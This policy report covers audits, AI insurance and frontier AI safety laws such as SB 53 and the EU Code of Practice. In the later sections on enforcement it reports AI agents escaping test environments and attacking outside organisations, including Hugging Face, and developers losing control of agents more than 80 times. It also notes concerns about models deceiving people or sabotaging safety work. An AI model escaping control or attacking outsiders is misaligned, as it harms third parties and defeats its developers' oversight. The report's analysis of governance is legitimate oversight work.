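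## Independent audits and insurance

In an independent audit, outsiders with access to non-public information check whether a developer does what it claims or what a standard requires. The companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028. Insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that do well in these audits. A developer that dropped a safety practice would then risk a bad report and a higher premium.

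### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims it tests every new model for hacking ability before its staff use the model in their work. The developer and an auditor first sign a contract that sets the scope of the audit. The auditor then turns the claim into questions with clear answers, such as which models count as new and who can grant an exception. The auditor also needs a standard to judge the answers against, which could be a law, industry guidance or the developer's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their methods and pass marks before they see any results, so nobody can adjust them afterwards.

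Next, to check this claim, the auditor needs a list of the company's models, the test logs, records of who used each model and when, and time with staff. It also needs to use the models, including versions without safeguards. To protect trade secrets, the auditor might work in the company's offices or on computers that the company monitors. But the company should not see the auditor's test questions, because it could train a model to answer them.

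The auditor then compares the date of each test with the date when staff first used the model, repeats some of the tests, and asks employees what happens when testing would delay a project. It might find, for example, that the company tested 11 of its 12 models on time but never tested the twelfth, a coding model that only its engineers use. If the company refuses without good reason to hand over the records, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

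The developer can review a draft and correct factual mistakes. The final report sets out what the auditor examined, what it concluded and why, how confident it is, and what the developer should fix. In this case, the auditor would conclude that the claim is false for one model. The developer's directors and senior executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report. The public might get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

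The consequences of a bad audit result depend on who reads the report. A large customer could refuse to buy, an insurer could raise its premium, and a regulator could open an investigation. If only the company reads it, it can fix the problem or ignore it. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, and nobody outside the company has a right to see them.

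Even a good audit result can be out of date within days, because the developer can change the model's filters or give it new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse, or drop to a lower grade, when something important changes.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but not its internal models or its model weights. They therefore think auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

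### How an audit standard spreads practices

An auditor with several clients can see how each of them handles the same problem. If two developers keep a reliable list of the models their staff use and a third does not, the auditor can recommend a list to the third without revealing where the idea came from. A common standard is more powerful because it applies even to developers that would never have asked for advice. If the standard requires developers to repeat their hacking tests after every major update, each client has to do so or explain in its audit report why it did not.

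A shared standard makes audit results easier to compare. Without one, a careful developer and a careless one can both say that outsiders have checked their safety work. If both undergo the same audit and only one passes, buyers who can see the results have a reason to prefer that developer.

These benefits are still mostly predictions. The best evidence so far is that outside testers have found problems that developers then fixed, but this doesn't show that practices spread from one developer to another. Confidentiality agreements limit what auditors can pass on, and developers may worry that an auditor they share with a competitor will leak their secrets. Outside certification brought no detectable improvement in the American chemical industry, so a common standard helps only if the practices it requires are effective.

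### Four levels of assurance

Audits can vary greatly in depth. A few weeks of testing one product might support a reassuring headline but would reveal little about the company's other activities. Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. The paper also estimates costs but stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

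| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; about $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
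| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

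An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, so it could report that it repeated the company's tests and that staff followed the release procedure.

At AAL-3, the audit's conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who suspected the company of cheating whenever it could would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

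In the earlier example, an AAL-1 audit would probably miss the untested coding model, because the auditor would examine one system and rely on the company's account of the others. An AAL-2 audit would find the model if the sample included it. An AAL-3 auditor should find it, because they would have continuous information about the company's models and its use of computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it is feasible now and gives readers more evidence than a company's own assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers because it can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, and it covers more than a single system. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4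 were not yet feasible, but they hoped these levels would be by early 2027 and late 2027, respectively, assuming heavy investment.

This order is sensible, but readers could easily overestimate how much assurance the baseline provides. AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor, so they offer the least protection against the companies that most need watching. The risk of delays and leaked secrets probably deters developers from higher levels more than fees do.

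### Audits already done

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and use of the models. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions in the published version were reasonable.

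Other reviews have covered parts of what an audit would include. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it asked outsiders to criticize its risk assessment. They read earlier drafts and recommended changes. Those drafts dealt mainly with whether further training could make the model more dangerous. When METR assessed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also considered what later models might be able to do, based partly on what OpenAI had privately told it about the company's plans.

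Many developers also undergo conventional security audits. One common type, SOC 2, checks how a company protects its customers' data. These audits follow well-established methods but were not designed to show whether someone could steal a model's weights or whether an AI agent could escape from a test environment.

As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, including whether staff feel able to delay a launch. Reviewers had rarely seen training data or the inner workings of models, and they usually had a few weeks at most. These early audits therefore show that developers can give outsiders confidential information without disaster, but they show much less about how a developer would respond to an auditor who wanted to examine something it preferred not to show.

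### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. The energy company Enron, which collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

An auditor that takes no money from developers may still need their goodwill, as AISI does. Paying an auditor the same fee whatever it finds doesn't make it fully independent either, because it may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh.

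Brundage and colleagues propose several rules from finance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and avoid consulting for the companies they audit, and staff would wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditors would also limit how much of their income comes from any one client. Other fields often set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but it would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and only six companies signed the accord.

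Changing who pays would deal with the problem more directly. Insurers could hire the auditors, or a regulator could assign them and pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026, but they do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well either works. A levy looks like the better choice to start with, since an industry body or regulator could introduce one before developers have any insurance against catastrophes.

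A developer's internal audit team does not solve the payment problem, because its members still work for the company they are checking.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Audits also require a mixture of skills. Someone who can get a model to reveal a dangerous ability may know little about examining a company's decision records, and an experienced accountant may know little about testing models.

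Strict rules on independence would worsen the shortage of auditors, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI companies or still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. Similarly, a developer's recent employee could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it.

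Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation program with a basic qualification and additional ones in specialties such as biosecurity. Large professional firms could work with small specialist groups, and university researchers could train as part-time auditors. Accreditation helps buyers recognize competent auditors, but overly demanding exams and paperwork can slow the growth in their numbers. The proposal to let unaccredited specialists work under an accredited lead auditor is a reasonable compromise.

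Legal risk may keep auditors away too. A small firm that earns $500,000 from an audit could be sued over a disaster that costs billions, or by a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues therefore favor legal protection for auditors that follow accepted good practice. But the protection has to be narrow, or victims could find that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

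### No agreed criteria, and box-ticking

There is no widely accepted, detailed set of criteria for auditing a frontier developer. An early standard called AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers that includes METR and RAND. It covers how an evaluation is run, including the evaluator's conflicts of interest, its access and any limits on what it can publish, but not how safe a developer has to be.

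Auditors often have to use the developer's own framework as their standard, and a vague framework is easy to satisfy. They should therefore also report whether the framework itself is adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider industry best practice as well.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai would like the companies to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work.

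When audit criteria are precise, companies may learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. For example, if auditors count how many tests a developer runs, the developer can run many easy ones. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and by searching for weaknesses in whatever way seems promising, as security specialists already do when they break into companies' networks with permission.

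Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, repeat some audits to see whether a second team reached the same conclusions, and fine or disqualify bad auditors. The US body is a useful precedent, but its inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures while missing larger problems, and financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

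### Auditors' own interests

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules under the accord. It argues that a credible market would protect both the public and careful auditors, who face cheaper, careless competitors. Desai, who wrote the article, is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited AI audits it discusses. Strict qualifications could bring business to established firms and keep out newer ones.

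The researchers have interests too, since contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance business. AIUC and the professional body for American accountants recently began offering a service that combines a SOC 2 audit and AIUC's own certification of AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Desai praises the service as a promising step.

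The criticism of the accord still holds, because anyone can read its two pages and see that they don't define an auditor. Commercial interests matter more when firms propose a remedy. The group that writes the auditor qualifications should include people who don't sell audits, and it should have to show that the qualifications predict good audits.

### How insurance could reward safety practices

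An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can offer safer customers lower premiums, inspect customers, require a deductible, or refuse to cover those that lack a basic precaution. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use multi-factor authentication. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants, and bases premiums partly on the results.

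A hypothetical developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and an insurer covers all of it. The insurer's average cost is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is the fair premium before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. If better testing cuts the chance to 0.6%, the fair premium falls to $6 million.

The developer saves $4 million a year, so the tests pay for themselves if they cost less than that. A rival that skips them pays $4 million more, which works like the penalty in the free-riding example. But the insurer has to believe the risk has fallen, and an audit could convince it. If the audit costs $1 million, the developer still saves money if the tests cost less than $3 million.

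Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer runs the tests, it charges $10 million either way. A developer that pays for the tests still gets no discount, while the insurer bears the loss if something goes wrong. Insurance makes developers safer only if the insurer's discounts, conditions and inspections outweigh this effect.

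### Where the price signal fails

Premiums are a poor guide to losses larger than the policy covers. Suppose the possible loss in the example is $50 billion, but the policy covers only the first $1 billion. Cutting the chance of that loss from 1% to 0.6% prevents an average of $200 million in losses a year, but it lowers the fair premium by only $4 million, or 2% of the benefit.

The developer might be legally responsible for the other $49 billion, which would give it a strong reason to be careful if it could pay. A company that would go bankrupt first can ignore the damage it couldn't pay for. Trout thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Smaller developers might not survive it. A catastrophe could cost far more than that, and no insurer could compensate people for human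 extinction.

Insurers also need data to set a price. Suppose five developers each operate for ten years. If each has a 1% chance of a major loss every year, there is about a 60% chance that none of them has one. If the annual risk is 0.6%, the chance is about 74%. The most likely record in both cases is no losses, so an insurer could not tell from it whether the developers deserved a discount. By the end of ten years, the models would also be very different from those at the start.

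Insurers can sometimes manage without good data if they know which dangers to worry about. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but Trout finds that it did not destabilize the market for cyber insurance. They did much worse with dangers they had hardly considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. Insurers are now aware of the risk of AI catastrophes, though many have responded by trying not to cover them.

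### What insurers offer now

In December 2025, few policies mentioned AI. Developers relied mainly on three ordinary kinds of cover:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a customer sues over a faulty product, such as an AI agent that writes code with a serious bug.
- Commercial general liability insurance may pay if an AI system in a physical product injures someone or damages property.
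- Cyber insurance may occasionally pay if an AI agent creates a security hole or makes a data breach worse.

At the time, Trout reported that brokers expected these policies to cover most of the everyday AI losses seen by then. Catastrophes were less likely to be covered, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single event.

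Insurance cover for ordinary AI losses became less certain in 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and most brokers' clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

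Many insurance policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that insurers were divided and had no clear standard. US courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, but a company may have to sue to find out whether it is covered.

Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic had also promised some compensation with no upper limit, and the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising.

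Exclusions remove the price signal, since an insurer that will not pay for AI losses has no reason to check how a developer prevents them. But they can create a market for separate AI policies, because companies know they lack cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to approve the exclusions insurers have requested, and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to carry explicit AI cover.

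*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build a strong American market for AI insurance. Allen's main concern is that businesses without cover will be slow to adopt AI. A market designed for those businesses could cover common mistakes well but still exclude the rare disasters that frontier developers might cause.

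### The case for compulsory, pooled cover

Trout thinks that insurance for catastrophes will not appear without government action. Developers have little reason to buy it while their competitors do without, and insurers do not want to sell it. Insurers suggested to Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cover well above $500 million might not be available at any price.

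A badly designed insurance requirement would change little. If the law made many AI companies buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers could still exclude catastrophes. The largest developers could also use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The risk would then stay within the corporate group, and no outsider would have a reason to demand safer practices.

Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, including those involving weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating and could not be a captive, meaning one owned by the developer it insures.

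Ordinary insurers would probably not offer this much cover, so the developers would have to pool the risk. According to Trout, the best way would be to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. It would return any surplus to its members, who would all gain from research that prevented accidents. It could also borrow their engineers and use pressure from other members to get a careless developer to improve. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

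If the developers could not agree on a mutual, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this to cost more and do less to prevent accidents, but the threat of it might persuade developers to cooperate.

Pooling works best when there are many members whose losses are unrelated. Frontier AI has few developers, and one widely used piece of faulty software could cause losses at several of them at once. If five developers each paid $150 million a year, the mutual would have collected $1.5 billion after two years, less than one full claim of $2 billion. It would need capital from its members at the start, backing from other insurers, or a right to demand more money after a disaster.

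Critics doubt that anyone could price the risk accurately. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell which companies are safest. Trout replies that an insurer could charge according to the size of a developer's business and where customers use its models, and could refuse to cover developers that lacked basic protections. Charging by size would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but it would not reward a developer for testing its models more carefully than a competitor of the same size.

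Insurance may also do more to bring laggards up to the usual standard than to raise that standard. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what others in the industry do. A mutual insurer that covered every leading developer could reduce its payouts by helping each of them meet the existing standard. It would have less reason to develop a better one, since members that hadn't adopted it would look negligent. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals.

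Another objection is that governments might leave safety to the insurer and fail to develop their own expertise. Trout accepts that this is a real danger but notes that insurers sometimes help regulators, for instance by testing a safety measure that the law later requires. AIUC, which employs Trout, did not fund the research.

Brundage and colleagues see insurance as more useful for the ordinary risks of running AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They are probably right about premiums, but the stronger argument for compulsory cover is that it would create an organization with billions of dollars at stake and the power to inspect developers. It could also hire the auditors, so that developers no longer chose their own. If the organization were a mutual, owned by the developers it insures, it would still be spending its members' money on checking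 them. An underwriting association run by outside insurers might therefore make audits more independent, even if it did less to prevent accidents in other ways.

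## Writing voluntary practices into law

The European Union and three American states have now turned some voluntary practices into legal duties, which a developer cannot repeal the way it can cancel an audit or rewrite its safety framework. They mostly chose practices that leading developers already followed, so the laws do more to pressure developers to keep their commitments than to expand those commitments.

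### From company policy to legal duty

The safety framework is the clearest example of a voluntary practice becoming law. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish one, and a year later *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that the state "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would check their claims. SB 53, which California passed that September, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework.

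The law kept the structure that companies had devised. METR's side-by-side comparison of extracts from their frameworks and the matching legal clauses shows clear overlap. For instance, most companies used capability thresholds, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The main change is that a developer now breaks the law if it violates its framework or misleads people about its compliance. It can still loosen the framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

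SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the developer, including where to set a threshold and which safeguards to apply above it. It also does not require a developer to stop if its safeguards fall short, although the Seoul signatories had accepted that they might have to.

The law covers only very large harms. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If criminals used a model to carry out 100 separate attacks that each did $20 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

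The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than SB 53. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer could probably satisfy SB 53 by promising stronger safeguards for a model with "significant" biological risk. Under the code, it would need a threshold that can be tested, such as the share of a laboratory procedure that a novice can complete with the model's help. Because at least one level must be unreached, the developer has to plan safeguards before it needs them.

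Signatories may also go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code requires them to set criteria for that judgment but lets them choose the criteria.

### Who has to do what, and by when

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; signing the code is optional | Frontier developers, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
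| Main documents | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Public framework, plus a public report on each new model | Public framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No annual audit; outside tests of models, with exceptions | None required | None required |
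| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits could matter a great deal because without them, a state has to rely on what a company publishes, on whistleblowers or on an investigation to learn whether the company followed its framework.

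The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million but a California fine of at most $1 million, which is less than its revenue for half an hour. If skipping a promised test let the company release a model early and gain $50 million, a single California fine would not deter it, though the publicity might.

Short reporting deadlines can also fail to produce prompt reports. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may have more time after an incident to report it.

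### Four ways to make a practice binding

SB 53 takes the simplest approach, requiring each company to follow its own policy. Legislators do not have to know which tests work, and each company can choose methods that suit its models. But two companies can both obey the law while offering very different levels of protection.

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing severe risks, and a voluntary code explains in detail how to meet them. A company that signs and follows the code can use it as evidence of compliance if the European Commission asks. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show that it meets them some other way, which creates work and legal risk.

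A law can also refer to outside standards, which lets the detailed rules change without a new vote. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. In Europe, a formal standard would eventually replace the code as the main way to show compliance. But companies help write these documents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that companies' role in setting standards and their discretion under the EU AI Act could weaken the limits on AI agents.

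Liability can make a practice binding even if no AI law mentions it, because courts often judge negligence by what others in the industry do. If five of six developers monitored their hacking tests in real time, the sixth would struggle to justify not doing so. But courts do not have to accept a whole industry's low standards. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

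Courts have barely begun to apply these principles to frontier AI. Florida's case against OpenAI includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Liability also works slowly, since it usually takes effect after someone has been hurt.

### California's law after almost a year

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the most detailed study of SB 53 in November 2026. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to the dilemma of acting too early or waiting too long. It is meant to produce the evidence needed to write better laws.

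By that standard, much of the work remains to be done. Singer and colleagues list basic questions that California has not settled, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to improve outside testing, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

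Several contributors have ties to what they studied. One writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report that recommended the approach and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but given these ties, their support for building on the approach is not surprising. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague agreement with them, although the principles come from its own framework and go well beyond the law's aims.

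Little of what companies tell the state will reach their competitors directly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Other developers will have to learn from anonymized summaries, which the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. More detailed summaries will do more to help safety practices spread.

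The first public dispute about compliance began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

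OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

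Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. Whoever was right, the dispute exposed a weakness in the law, because the duty to follow a rule has little force if the company can explain what the rule means on the day it releases the model the rule was supposed to restrain.

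### California sues OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over a different failure, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

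The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. SB 53 would have been little help because its disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the break-in. Under that law, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, and the break-in caused no deaths or injuries.

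OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and then asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise that organization's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not an agent's sabotage of only its own developer's systems, which could be an equally important warning.

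The complaint shows how much a company can leave out when it decides what to disclose. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Some of the others may have been minor. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated and published detailed reports. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

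No court has yet tested these allegations. If California wins, the fines could be small. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so fines for 80 violations would total $400,000. The sum could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. California also wants court orders that are a more serious threat, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations.

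The suit also shows that a voluntary promise can have legal force without an AI-specific law. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring people that its tests were secure. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the state's argument that the technology may be new but the laws against deceiving the public are not. Any state with a similar consumer law could try the same approach against a developer that makes false claims about its safety work, though it would be much harder to use against one that makes no claims.

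### The European Commission's planned investigations

The Commission may soon test the stronger European penalties. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organizations. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has only sent questions and is assessing the answers.

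Its main legal problem is that the AI Act exempts research. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. When the first inquiries became public, lawyers had already questioned whether the Act covered such failures, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Each side has a reasonable argument. Legislators exempted research so that scientists could build and test models without the paperwork required to sell a product, and reading the exemption narrowly could burden universities as well as companies. But the exemption makes less sense when an experiment harms outsiders. A developer that already sells powerful models in Europe must manage severe risks, and it would be odd if that duty didn't cover its most dangerous work.

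If the Commission loses this argument, it could fine a developer up to 3% of revenue for mishandling a released model but might be unable to penalize one whose internal model attacks a hospital. Legislators would then have to close the gap, as OpenAI has asked California to do.

### Whether legal duties teach companies to promise less

A law that requires companies to keep their safety promises gives them a reason to make fewer. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI got into trouble over a safeguard that SB 53 never required it to promise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the next framework should say "may" instead of "will".

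Larger fines can give a company more reason to weaken its safety promises. Suppose a strict promise carries a 5% chance of an accidental breach. With a $1 million fine, the promise costs the company $50,000 on average, which gives it little reason to weaken the promise. A $600 million fine raises the average cost to $30 million, which gives it a strong reason to do so. However, the larger fine also gives the company a strong reason to keep any promise it cannot avoid making.

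Heavy penalties therefore work best when the law sets a minimum for what companies must promise. The EU's approach does this to some extent by requiring companies to define measurable risk levels. California could do something similar when it decides how much detail frameworks should include. Regulators could also treat honest mistakes more leniently than deliberate breaches or concealment, which would make ambitious promises less risky.

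It is too early to say how large the effect is. Several developers have loosened their promises to pause, but competition could explain that at least as well as fear of the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53's demands were already very low, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Such low demands make a breach more embarrassing, but they also leave little to weaken.

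### Whether rules freeze immature methods

Another worry is that legislators will lock in tests that soon become obsolete. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that SB 53 avoids this and leaves room for experiment because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements. This is a good defense, but it works because the law requires so little.

The events of 2026 suggest that legal definitions go out of date as easily as tests do. California and the EU both avoided prescribing exact methods, but the break-ins showed that their rules on incidents and research did not clearly cover agents that attack outsiders during a test. In a related criticism, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats an AI system as having clear boundaries and fairly stable risks after release, while an agent can use new tools and change its behavior as it works.

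Legislators could make legal definitions easier to update. SB 53 lets California's Department of Technology recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but a recommendation does not change the law. The EU can revise its code more easily than the Act, which is an advantage of putting the details in the code.

### Federal law and the states

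Congress could also preempt the state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. Developers would like one national rule instead of many different state rules, and this is a fair request if the national rule is at least as protective. But Congress might override the state rules and put little in their place.

Several attempts in Congress to block state AI rules have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long ban on such rules from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to add preemption to a defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

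President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The claim is more certain for presidents than for agencies, because an agency can sometimes override state law with authority from Congress.

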